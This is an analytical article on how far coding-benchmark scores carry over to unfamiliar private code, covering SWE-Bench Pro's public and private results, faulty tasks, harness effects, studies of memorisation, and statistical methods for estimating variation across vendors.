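| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% ± 3.1 | 51.5% ± 5.5 | 10.0 ± 6.3 | 3.7 to 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% ± 3.6 | 43.4% ± 6.0 | 15.7 ± 7.0 | 8.7 to 22.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% ± 3.6 | 44.7% ± 6.1 | 10.3 ± 7.0 | 3.3 to 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% ± 3.6 | 47.1% ± 6.1 | 4.8 ± 7.1 | −2.3 to 11.9 |

The range for Opus 4.6's drop on private code includes zero, running from a score 2.3 points higher to one 11.9 points lower. This doesn't show that Opus 4.6 performs equally well on unfamiliar code, because the range also includes the 10-point drop of Meta's two Muse Spark models. For the other three models, the range stays above zero. The average drop across the four models is about 10 points.

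Muse Spark 1.1 failed 38.5% of the public tasks and 48.5% of the private ones, so its failure rate was about a quarter higher on private code.

The two columns may still differ in ways other than the code. Morph reports the harness used for the private runs but not their turn limit, which was 250 for the public runs unless Scale marked them otherwise. Morph also counts only three public runs as using mini-swe-agent, and Opus 4.6 is not one of them. The table above follows Deng and colleagues' own leaderboard, which marks five runs as using mini-swe-agent, including Opus 4.6. The fifth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 46.1% on the public code to 32.2% on the private code, but Morph says its private run used the older harness, so the two scores aren't a matched pair.

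The margins of error are probably too narrow as well, because they treat every task as independent, and tasks from one codebase tend to succeed or fail together. In the first round of tests, every model resolved less than 10% of tasks in some public codebases, while some models resolved more than 50% in others. Scale would probably have found a somewhat different drop with a different set of 18 companies.

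Opus 4.6 ranks fourth of these models on the public set and second on the private set, while GPT-5.4 falls from second to fourth. Morph recommends the private column to anyone choosing a model for private code. Those scores are more relevant to that choice, but they can't establish which of these two models is better, because Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 3.7 points and each score has a margin of error of about six points.

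### Faulty tasks

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. It withdrew that recommendation in July, after its audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. AI agents investigated each task with access to its code and tests, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

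The faults fall into four groups:

- Some tests insist on details of the solution that the description never mentions.
- Some descriptions leave out behaviour that the tests require and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Some tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes.
- Some descriptions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

Morph relays an example of a misleading description from a report on Scale's code repository. In a task from the music server Navidrome, the written instructions require a function to return an empty value, but the test expects a value with the identifier 1, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

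The audit is fairly convincing because the engineers formed their own view before they saw the automated analysis, and they marked more tasks as broken than the agents did. The engineers didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so there may be more faults. OpenAI is not neutral, since its models compete on this benchmark. Datacurve, which makes the DeepSWE benchmark, had found similar problems in May. According to Morph, its audit found that the tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted incorrect ones 8.5% of the time. Scale has not confirmed those figures.

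A model can sometimes pass a broken task. OpenAI notes that the best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed what a strict test required, or passed a weak test with an incomplete solution.

OpenAI audited only the public set. Scale made the private tasks by the same process, so they probably have the same kinds of faults, but no published audit shows how many are broken. The share of broken tasks in each set affects the measured drop from public to private scores. Suppose an agent resolves 60% of the sound tasks in both sets and none of the broken ones. If 20% of public tasks and 35% of private tasks are broken, it scores 48% on the public set and 39% on the private set, a drop of nine points with no loss of ability on private code.

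If the same share of tasks is broken in both sets, the measured drop is too small. If 30% of the tasks in each set are impossible, for example, a measured drop of 10 points means a drop of about 14 points on the sound tasks. The private set may have more faults, though. Many people outside Scale have used the public tasks and reported errors in them, and Deng and colleagues removed some outdated or unintended tests in February 2026. Only Scale and the people it gives access to can check the private tasks. The writers of the private task descriptions may also have had less to work from, if the startups documented their changes less thoroughly than established open-source projects do.

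### Effects of the harness

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, ran the public tasks in Terminus-2, a harness that gives the model only a command line. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the resulting scores with those from runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and with AI developers' self-reported scores.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Reported by its developer |
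|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |

Switching to Codex raised GPT-5.4 nano's score by almost 15 points, more than most of the drops between public and private code. Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by about six points in Terminus-2, but GPT-5.4 led by about seven on Scale's leaderboard, with mini-swe-agent. Both harnesses work through the command line, so even a modest change in set-up can reverse the order of two models. Some of the reversal may come from other settings, such as time limits and computing resources.

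The harness must affect private scores too, because the same agents do the same kind of work there. Using one harness for both sets removes much of its effect on the comparison, but perhaps not all. A harness with good search tools might help more in an unfamiliar codebase than in one the model has partly memorized. The 10-point average drop therefore applies to these models in mini-swe-agent, and it might be larger or smaller in another harness.

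CAIS also found that in some set-ups the agent could access existing solutions, which can inflate scores. Outsiders can't check whether Scale's private runs had this problem.

### Version 2 and the missing private scores

Scale released SWE-Bench Pro V2 on 22 September 2026. According to Morph, which read the new documentation, V2 has 642 validated tasks from 11 codebases, 89 fewer tasks than the old public set. OpenAI had judged between 200 and 249 tasks broken, so Scale must have repaired many of them or disagreed that they were broken. The reference solutions pass the tests in all 642 tasks. The agent now works offline, and Scale grades its solution in a fresh environment. V2 also has a subset of difficult tasks called HARD-51.

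Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, a page from Scale's evaluation group, listed these top scores in October 2026:

| Model | Harness | V2, all tasks | V2, difficult tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% ± 0.4 | 98.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | mini-swe-agent | 99.2% ± 0.45 | 92.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% ± 0.5 | 92.2% |

A score of 99.4% on 642 tasks means about four failures. On the 51 difficult tasks, Opus 5 failed one and the other two models failed four each. The three models' scores on the full set have overlapping margins of error, so the public set can no longer rank the best models and would hardly show an improvement in a later one.

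The repairs to the tasks probably account for part of the rise. Morph relays Anthropic's own report that the later Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.9%, probably on the old public set. A newer model in the same series is unlikely to be 10 points worse at the same work, so it is more likely that many of the failures on the old set came from faulty tasks. If the private set has similar faults and Scale has not repaired them, even a perfect agent would score well below 100% there.

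No model from late 2026 has a published private score. Morph's copy of the private leaderboard lists 14 models, with Muse Spark 1.1 at the top, but not Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 Argon or GPT-6 Astra. Morph reports that Scale's older leaderboards have not changed since 9 July. The 48-point gap between Opus 5's 99.4% and Muse Spark 1.1's 51.5% does not measure how much worse models do on private code, because the two scores come from different models, harnesses and versions of the tasks.

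New private runs could also compromise the code's secrecy, because testing a model that runs on its developer's servers requires Scale to send parts of the private code there. Scale Labs allows a model on its leaderboards only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. But the private leaderboard has five models from OpenAI and four from Anthropic, released over more than a year, so either Scale doesn't apply the rule to this set or it doesn't count its own test runs as an encounter. Either way, the code remains unseen only if the developers don't train on what Scale sends them.

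The 10-point drop therefore describes models from the first half of 2026. The newest models have solved nearly all the public tasks, so they may have closed the gap, or they may still fail many private tasks. To find out, Scale could check the private tasks as it did the public ones and then run Opus 5 on both sets in the same harness.

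## Telling unfamiliar code from difficult code

A drop in scores like the one on SWE-Bench Pro's private company code can have several causes. The models may have memorised solutions to the public tasks, which would inflate their public scores. The private tasks may be harder, so that any programmer would fail more of them. Or the models may not know the companies' conventions, such as which internal library to call and in what order.

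A company needs to know why a model does worse on its code than on public tasks, because the remedy depends on the cause. Suppose a model resolves 60% of public tasks and 45% of the tasks at Arden, the pump maker from the earlier examples. If the model doesn't know Arden's conventions, documentation may help. If it memorised the public tasks, 45% may be its normal performance, and documentation would do little. If Arden's tasks are harder, its engineers could try giving the model smaller ones.

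### Asking models what they remember

In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks chosen from 1,699 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had reviewed. By February 2026, the best score had risen only six points in six months, to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark: faulty tasks and models' memory of the answers.

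OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one for faults. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). That share can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

Memory can help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task's tests require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the idea that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. The model could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark. A model has no release notes to remember for private code, so the same kind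 of fault would make private tasks look harder.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task. GPT-5 could see the description, the human fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details without giving them away. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of the description and the fix, including exact line numbers, when given only a task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. OpenAI published examples but no count, so its account shows that the models had seen some of the answers but not how much this raised their scores.

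In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reviewers gave each model a task's identifier and a small part of the issue, then revealed the rest piece by piece. On more than 65% of the tasks, every model produced correct details that the reviewers had not yet revealed. On more than 18%, every model produced such details about the fix itself or its tests. The 65% includes names of files and functions, which a programmer who knows Django well could often guess.

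### Naming the faulty file

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested how much of this knowledge is specific to the benchmark. They gave ten models the text of issues from inside and outside SWE-bench, along with the project's name but no code or list of files. For each issue, the model had to name a file that the human fix had changed.

| Source of the tasks | Tasks | OpenAI o3 | Range for ten models |
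|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 60–76% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 69% | 57–71% |
| Newer issues from SWE-bench's projects | 217 | 59% | 43–59% |
| Popular Python projects outside SWE-bench | 245 | 55% | 46–56% |
| C# projects | 75 | 30% | 20–36% |

(The paper's abstract gives 53% as the highest score outside SWE-bench's projects, but its chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus.)

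Some issues mention the file's path. When Liang and colleagues removed issues that contained paths or import statements, o3 still scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 47% on the outside projects, which include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch.

They distinguish memory of particular tasks from a more general bias towards SWE-bench's twelve projects. Their figures support the memory explanation much better. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy was 67% on SWE-bench Verified, 50.0% on newer issues from the same projects and 50.4% on the outside projects. Almost the whole drop therefore occurred between older and newer issues, and switching to other popular projects made no further difference.

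Part of the drop may still come from difficulty. OpenAI's engineers selected the Verified tasks partly for clear descriptions, which make the right file easier to guess. Newer issues may also concern files that didn't exist when a model was trained.

In another test, the models saw only the code just before the lines that the human fix changed, and had to continue it. The share of Verified tasks in which a model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly ranged from 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus). Some of these matches may be good guesses, since many of the human fixes are very short. Running this test on other tasks would have shown how often models guess right, but Liang and colleagues didn't do so.

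None of these percentages estimates how far memory raises the resolve rate, because a coding agent that doesn't remember where the faulty file is can search for it.

### Disguising a familiar project

Chen and colleagues measured the effect on the resolve rate by keeping the tasks and changing how the codebase looks. They made four changes:

- They reworded the issue.
- They renamed the project's own files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`.
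- They reordered definitions within the files that the human fix had touched.
- They rewrote the code near the fix so that it did the same thing in another way.

A translator program between the agent and the codebase handled the renaming by replacing the names in everything the agent read and restoring the originals in the agent's commands. The researchers ran the project's tests on the reordered and rewritten code to confirm that the bug remained and everything else still worked.

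| Model | Original tasks | Renaming only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not run | 42.3% |

Together, the four changes lowered the models' scores by between 6.0 and 14.4 points. Gemini's score fell the most, but it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. Renaming caused most of the drop. Rewording the issue made no difference to the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by two points.

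The agents also needed more actions on the disguised tasks. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but produced the same fix. DeepSeek took about 100 actions per disguised task, up from 46, and lost the fewest points. GPT-5.4-mini took 20, up from 11, and lost almost twice as many points. An agent that searches thoroughly can apparently make up for some of its missing knowledge.

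The disguise might make the code harder for everyone. "Ledger" is a worse name than "Query" for something that queries a database, and it would slow down a human newcomer too. To check this, Chen and colleagues also disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model resolved 17.27% of them both with the original names and with the disguise, which suggests that the new names did not make tasks much harder to solve.

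The check is useful but small. It covered only one model, which resolved just 19 of the 110 tasks. If the disguise had reduced its successes by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have resolved four or five fewer, a difference that chance could hide. Still, this is the best available evidence that familiarity raises resolve rates on well-known tasks, because the underlying bugs and tests stayed the same.

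### Comparing older and newer tasks

A simpler approach is to test models on code written after their training data ends, or at least after a benchmark became popular. For *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) collected 1,319 tasks from issues opened in 93 Python projects between January 2024 and April 2025. The best combination of model and harness they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands, resolved 19.25% of these tasks and, with the same settings, 43.20% of those in SWE-bench Verified.

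The 24-point gap is much larger than the drop from disguising a project. To see whether unfamiliar projects caused it, Zhang and colleagues divided the new tasks by origin. The agent resolved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from projects already in SWE-bench and 18.89% of the 1,103 from other projects. The four-point difference has a margin of error of about six points. The other projects were also smaller on average, which should have made them easier, so the difference may understate the effect of an unfamiliar project. But even on SWE-bench's own projects, the agent scored 20 points lower than on SWE-bench Verified.

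Difficulty could explain much of those 20 points. The agent resolved 48% of the new tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file. It resolved under 10% of those whose fix changed at least three files or more than 100 lines, and none of those whose fix changed seven or more files. The median fix in SWE-bench-Live changes 24 lines, while many Verified tasks need only one or two.

A different mix of tasks can produce a large gap in scores even if memory plays no part. Suppose an agent resolves 48% of small tasks and 10% of large ones, whether or not it knows the project. It would score about 40% on a benchmark where 80% of the tasks are small, and about 20% on one where 25% are small. The new tasks also came from an automated process, while engineers had checked the Verified tasks for unfair tests. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the two benchmarks on tasks of similar size,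 so their results can't show how much of the 24-point gap comes from memory and how much from difficulty.

If Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had memorised ordinary fixes from early 2024, it should have done better on those issues than on later ones, but its resolve rate showed no clear trend across issue dates. Perhaps models memorise benchmark tasks because these appear on many websites, and rarely memorise an ordinary fix that appears once or twice.

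### A study that found little difference

*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) compared 200 Python classes (groups of related functions and data) from older public projects with 200 from projects that appeared on GitHub after March 2025. Each model received only a skeleton of each class, with function names and descriptions, and had to write the code. This is apparently the class-level study that *From Observation to Explanation* summarised.

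Seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, passed between 25% and 34% of the tests on average, for both old and new classes. Six showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. GPT-OSS showed a statistically significant difference, but it was negligible in size and apparently favoured the new classes. Across the seven models, the differences ranged from about nine points in favour of the new classes to under five in favour of the old ones.

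The same models passed 84 to 89% of the tests on ClassEval, a set of classes that researchers wrote for testing. Their pass rates were therefore at least about 50 percentage points lower on real classes than on these artificial ones, but differed little between old and new real classes.

This is substantial evidence against a general penalty for unseen code. The models could not look anything up in the project, so a model that had memorized a class should have had a clear advantage. The new classes were also longer on average (188 lines against 74, not a statistically significant difference), which, if anything, should have lowered the scores on new code.

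The main weakness is that nobody outside the AI developers knows whether the models were trained on the "old" classes. Rahman and colleagues took them from projects in CodeSearchNet, which many developers have used to train code models. But CodeSearchNet contains separate functions rather than whole classes. A model may also have been trained on a function without memorizing it, as Giagnorio and colleagues' results for Code Llama suggest.

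The tests are another limitation. A program called Pynguin generated them from the original classes, and they exercised only 58.7% of the branches in the real code. They may therefore miss many mistakes, which then can't contribute to a measured difference between old and new code. The rest of the project was also missing for both groups, and this may have caused so many failures that they hid a small effect of familiarity.

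These results can fit with Chen and colleagues' if models benefit only from repeated exposure. Having seen a famous Django bug hundreds of times may help them, while having seen an obscure class once may not. In that case, models would lack the advantage on a company's private code that they have on famous benchmarks, but they might do about as well on it as on equally difficult public code that few people discuss.

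### Low scores as proof that code is unseen

Ou and colleagues built UnseenCodeBench to measure directly how much unknown conventions lower a model's performance. Its 252 tasks require a model to use functions from four recent projects, three in C++ and one in Python. Without any of the project's code in the prompt, five large models solved between 5.9% and 9.1% of the tasks on average.

Besides the projects' dates, the researchers cited these low scores as evidence that the models had not trained on the code.

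That argument is circular if the scores are then used to show that models do badly on unseen code. An evaluator might test a model on ten projects, find scores between 5% and 60%, and drop every project above 20% because she assumes the model has seen it. The remaining projects will have a low average whether the model has seen all ten or none, and she will have excluded any unseen project on which it did well. Ou and colleagues don't report dropping projects for this reason, but an evaluator who accepts low scores as proof that code is unseen can't discover that a model handles some unseen code well.

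Low scores without access to the code are unsurprising, because the models had to call functions whose names were not available to them. A human programmer would also fail without those names. Most of the C++ programs did not compile.

When the researchers added relevant code to the prompt, the averages rose to between 11.0% and 21.4%, but results varied greatly by project. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 39.4% of the tasks for Hexi, a library for binary data, and 2.2% of those for reaction, a programming framework. Both projects date from March 2025 and are similar in size, so the 37-point gap must come from something else that makes reaction or its tasks harder.

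Ou and colleagues then trained small models on each project's source code. The best, with 14 billion parameters, averaged 38.5%, well above the much larger models that had only retrieved code. This is better evidence that missing knowledge caused many of the failures, because the tasks stayed the same and only the model's knowledge of the project changed. But some of the improvement may come from practice. The researchers had turned the projects' own tests into training exercises in writing functions, which the benchmark also requires.

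### A language from one company's platform

Sometimes a vendor's language is unfamiliar as well as its code. Makers of industrial controllers, for example, have their own dialects. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) tests models on AgentScript, a language that Salesforce uses to specify the topics a customer-service agent may discuss, the actions it may take and the limits on its behaviour. *AgentScript-Eval* describes the language as absent from public code collections, although Salesforce publishes a guide to it.

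The benchmark has 100 tasks. The model must write an agent from a description in 30 tasks, repair a broken one in 40, and improve a working one in 30. The evaluators compile each program and run it through scripted conversations, and the program must behave correctly in all of them.

Without help, Claude Opus 4.8, the best of five models, succeeded on 25% of the tasks. No model wrote a correct agent from scratch. Opus succeeded on 53% of the tasks that involved improving an existing agent, probably because the existing program served as an example of the language. The evaluators then gave Opus several kinds of help.

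| Help for Claude Opus 4.8 | Programs that compile | Tasks passed | Agents written from scratch that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 25% | 0% |
| Two example programs | 60% | 21% | 10% |
| Compiler and test runs | 64% | 33% | 17% |
| Compiler, test runs and documentation files | 89% | 28% | 7% |
| Compiler, test runs and Salesforce's plugin | 86% | 14% | 13% |
| The same plugin with a rewritten guide | 98% | 37% | 10% |

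With examples and documentation, Opus learned to write valid AgentScript, but its agents did not reliably behave correctly. One reason is that some of the language's settings look like plain English but have specific effects. If a programmer turns on `require_user_confirmation` for a simple lookup, the program still compiles, but the agent stops to ask the customer for permission.

Rewriting the plugin's guide raised Opus's score from 14% to 37%. The rewrite cut the main file from 830 lines to 461 and moved the details into files that the agent could open when needed, but the total amount of reference text hardly changed. The same rewrite raised Claude Sonnet 5's score only from 16% to 23%, and Sonnet did better with the plain documentation files, at 27%. With 100 tasks, many of these differences could be due to chance, though Opus's 23-point improvement is too large for that.

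The benefit of the compiler and test runs is less certain than the table suggests. Without these tools, Opus wrote one program, which passed if any of three runs succeeded. With them, Opus could run the task's own acceptance checks and revise its program, which SWE-bench doesn't allow. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the evaluators scored the agent's final program or the best one it produced, and scoring the best one would favour the agent.

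*AgentScript-Eval* shows that the right help can almost completely make up for unfamiliar syntax. It doesn't establish how much of the remaining failure comes from unfamiliarity, because nobody tested the models on equivalent agents in a well-known language or measured how many of the tasks a human programmer would pass.

### A design that separates the causes

An evaluator could separate the causes much better by combining parts of these studies. She would need three sets of tasks: old public tasks that models may remember, public tasks newer than the model's training data, and tasks from a held-out vendor such as Arden. She would match the sets by programming language, type of change, codebase size, number of files and lines in the human fix, and how detailed the description is. Engineers would check all the tests by the same rules.

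She would then give the tasks to the model and to programmers who know none of the codebases. Finally, the model would attempt Arden's tasks again with Arden's documentation. In both runs it could read the source code, but in the run without documentation the evaluator would remove the manuals and design notes. The results might look like this:

| | Old public tasks | New public tasks | Arden's tasks | Arden's tasks with documentation |
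|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 68% | 60% | 42% | 50% |
| Programmers new to the code | 62% | 62% | 54% | not tested |

In this invented example, the programmers find old and new public tasks equally hard, so the model's eight-point advantage on the old ones probably comes from memory. The evaluator could check this by disguising the old tasks, as Chen and colleagues did. The model's score falls by 18 points from the new public tasks to Arden's, while the programmers' score falls by eight. Difficulty accounts for roughly eight of the model's 18 points, and the other ten suggest that the model has a particular problem with Arden's code. Documentation recovers eight points, so much of that problem is probably that the model lacks knowledge Arden has written down.

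Documentation might help with any codebase, so the model should also attempt the new public tasks with and without their projects' manuals. If the manuals add two points on those tasks, only about six of the eight points are specific to Arden. The evaluator should also try more than one version of the documentation, because the rewritten AgentScript guide changed the result so much.

The subtraction assumes that the same things are hard for programmers and models, which is only partly true. A model can read a thousand files quickly, so a large codebase may be less difficult for it than for a person. Comparing programmers' results within each type of task would show where this assumption fails.

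The documentation test needs the fewest resources and is the most precise part, because the model attempts the same tasks twice. Suppose Arden supplies 300 tasks, and the model solves 15% of them only with documentation and 7% only without it. The eight-point gain then has a margin of error of about five points, compared with about eight if each condition used a separate set of 300 tasks.

The human baseline is much more expensive. If programmers attempted only 60 tasks from each set, the difference between their two scores would have a margin of error of about 18 points, too large to detect the eight-point difference in the example. Recording how long they take on each task, as well as whether they succeed, would give a better measure of difficulty for the same money.

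## How far results from a few vendors extend to the next

Suppose a model resolved 47% of the tasks in a test on unfamiliar code from 18 companies. Arden, the pump maker from the earlier examples, was not one of them, and its engineers want to know how often the model would fail on their code. The answer depends partly on how much companies differ from one another, which a single percentage can't show.

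Suppose the model has an error rate of 30% at a third of vendors, 50% at another third and 70% at the rest. A firm that sells coding agents to hundreds of companies can plan with the average error rate, 50%. Arden is only one company, and its error rate is equally likely to be 30%, 50% or 70%. A regulator who must approve the model for every vendor would care most about the worst rate, 70%.

### Two levels of variation

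Statisticians describe results from several vendors with a two-level model. Each vendor has its own success rate, the share of its tasks that the code-generation model would resolve in the long run. These rates vary around an average, μ. The code-generation model resolves each task with a probability equal to that vendor's success rate.

The intraclass correlation, r, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between vendors:

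r = τ² / (μ(1 − μ))

Here τ² is the variance of the vendors' success rates (their average squared distance from μ), and μ(1 − μ) is the variance of all the passes and failures together. In the example above, the success rates are 70%, 50% and 30%, so τ² is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3, or 0.027. Dividing by 0.5 × 0.5 gives an r of 0.11.

r would be 0 if every vendor had the same success rate, and 1 if the model resolved every task at some vendors and none at the others. In this example, an r of only 0.11 goes with a 40-point gap between the best vendors and the worst.

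When r, the correlation between outcomes on tasks from the same vendor, is above zero, a second task from one vendor adds less information than a task from a new vendor. The design effect measures this loss and equals 1 + (m − 1)r with m tasks per vendor, because each task's outcome correlates with those of the m − 1 others from its vendor. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated tasks that would estimate the average just as precisely.

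### An example with 18 companies

The 47% comes from SWE-Bench Pro's private set, where Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 47.1% of 276 tasks from 18 companies, according to Morph. The number of tasks per company isn't public, so this example assumes all 18 supplied the same number, about 15.3 each. It also assumes an r of 0.1, since there is no published value for these companies.

The design effect is then 1 + 14.3 × 0.1, or about 2.4, and the effective sample is about 113 tasks. The 95% margin of error for the average grows from 5.9 points to 9.2.

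The range for the next vendor is much wider. The standard deviation of the vendors' success rates, τ, is √(0.1 × 0.471 × 0.529), or 15.8 points. The average is itself uncertain, with a standard error of 4.7 points. Together they give √(15.8² + 4.7²), or 16.5 points. With only 18 vendors, the usual multiplier is 2.11 instead of 1.96, so the margin is about 35 points. The 95% prediction interval for a new vendor's success rate therefore runs from about 12% to about 82%. (The same multiplier would widen the margin for the average to almost 10 points.)

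Other values of r give different results:

| Assumed r | Standard deviation between vendors | Effective sample | Margin for the average | Range for the next vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7 points | 215 tasks | ± 6.7 points | 31% to 64% |
| 0.05 | 11 points | 161 tasks | ± 7.7 points | 22% to 72% |
| 0.1 | 16 points | 113 tasks | ± 9.2 points | 12% to 82% |
| 0.2 | 22 points | 71 tasks | ± 11.6 points | 0% to 96% |

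These ranges assume that the vendors' success rates follow a bell curve. That is only an approximation, because it puts the lower limit in the last row just below zero, and a success rate can't be negative.

More testing at other companies would do little to narrow Arden's range. With a thousand tasks from each of the 18 companies, the margin for the average would still be 7.3 points. Testing thousands of companies could make that margin tiny, but Arden's range would still run from about 16% to 78%, because most of its width comes from real differences between vendors.

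The design effect also changes the comparison between public and private code. SWE-Bench Pro's public set has 731 tasks from only 11 codebases, or about 66 tasks each. If r is 0.1 there too, the design effect is 7.5 and the effective sample is about 97 tasks, fewer than for the private set. The margin for the difference between the two sets is then about 13 points. Of the four models with matched runs on both sets, only GPT-5.4 had a larger drop, at 15.7 points. The other three drops could have come from the choice of codebases. The margins that Deng and colleagues publish are reasonable for claims about these particular codebases but too narrow for claims about public and private code in general.

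### How large r might be

SWE-Bench Pro's public results allow a rough estimate of r. In the first results from Deng and colleagues, any model that resolved more than 50% of tasks in one codebase resolved less than 10% in another, a range of at least 40 points across the 11 codebases. A 40-point range typically corresponds to a standard deviation of about 13 points, and chance in samples of 66 tasks explains only a small part of that variation. For a model that averaged 23%, as the strongest did at the time, r would be about 0.07. The true value could be higher, because the range may exceed 40 points, or lower, because the calculation uses only the models whose results varied most.

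There is more evidence on what happens to agents' work after they submit it. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project can merge or reject. After accounting for traits of the change, the agent and the repository, Russo found an intraclass correlation of 0.40 for the time until an agent's pull request was merged or closed, and 0.26 for rejection.

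The figure for rejection can't go straight into the design effect formula because it describes an assumed continuous tendency towards rejection behind each yes-or-no outcome. If projects rejected half of all pull requests, 0.26 on that scale would correspond to an r of about 0.19, and r would be lower if they rejected fewer. Projects also reject working code for many reasons, such as a change in plans, so rejections may vary more between repositories than test failures do.

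Russo also compared agents with people in the same 280 repositories. The intraclass correlation for rejection was 0.27 for agents and 0.13 for people. Agents may depend more than people on how a project is organised. But pull request size showed a similar difference between the two groups, so part of the gap in rejection may exist before any review.

Scale could estimate r for the private set from the 18 companies' separate scores. If all 18 had the same true success rate of 47.1%, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 13 points. A standard deviation of 20 points would suggest an r of about 0.1, but with only 18 companies and about 15 tasks each, that result would be consistent with any r from roughly 0.03 to 0.3. An r of 0.1 is a reasonable assumption, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

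### Rare bad vendors

The more vendors there are, the lower the worst one's true success rate is likely to be. With the bell curve from the example, the lowest true rate would typically be about 18% among 18 vendors and about 8% among 100. Measured scores exaggerate these extremes. Even if all 18 vendors had the same true rate of 47.1%, the lowest score on 15 tasks each would typically be about 24% by chance.

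A regulator might ask for what share of vendors the model performs unacceptably, for example by resolving fewer than 20% of their tasks. If that share is q, the chance that 18 randomly chosen vendors include no such vendor is (1 − q)¹⁸, which is 5% when q is about 15%. An evaluator who finds none among 18 can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the share is at most about 15%.

| Vendors tested, none unacceptable | Upper bound on the share of unacceptable vendors (95% confidence) |
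|---|---|
| 18 | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one of the 18 turned out to be unacceptable, the bound would rise to about 24%. (These are shares of vendors, which are not the same as the failure rates per hour that safety engineers often use.)

The number of tasks per vendor does not affect this calculation, so a thousand tasks from each of the 18 vendors would still leave the bound at 15%. The evaluator still needs enough tasks to judge the model's performance at each vendor correctly. If the model's true success rate at one vendor is 15%, it has about a 40% chance of resolving at least three of 15 tasks there, which would make its performance look acceptable. With so few tasks, the real bound is weaker than the one in the table.

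The bound in the table holds whatever the shape of the distribution, so it is safer to use than the bell-curve estimate where poor results at one vendor could do serious harm. The bell curve puts only about 4% of vendors below 20%, but that figure depends on the curve's shape at the low end, where 18 vendors provide almost no evidence. A few companies might use an obscure language or an undocumented framework, and their results could fall far below all the others.

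### Standard errors that count vendors

An evaluator who has the result for each task can find the margin for the average without assuming a value of r. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which use the correlation in the data. The formula starts with the ordinary squared standard error. For every pair of tasks from the same vendor, it multiplies the two results' differences from the overall average. It then sums these products, divides by the square of the number of tasks, and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error. If a vendor's tasks tend to pass or fail together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

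For example, a model attempts ten tasks at each of three vendors and resolves eight, five and two, an average of 50%. The ordinary standard error is about 9 points, and the one clustered by vendor is about 14. Treating the three vendors' rates as three observations gives about 17. The clustered formula tends to give too low a figure when there are few vendors, so 17 points is more realistic here.

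The correction can be large. Miller applied it to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error tripled. That implies an r of roughly 0.5 among questions about the same passage. For another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error rose by only 10%.

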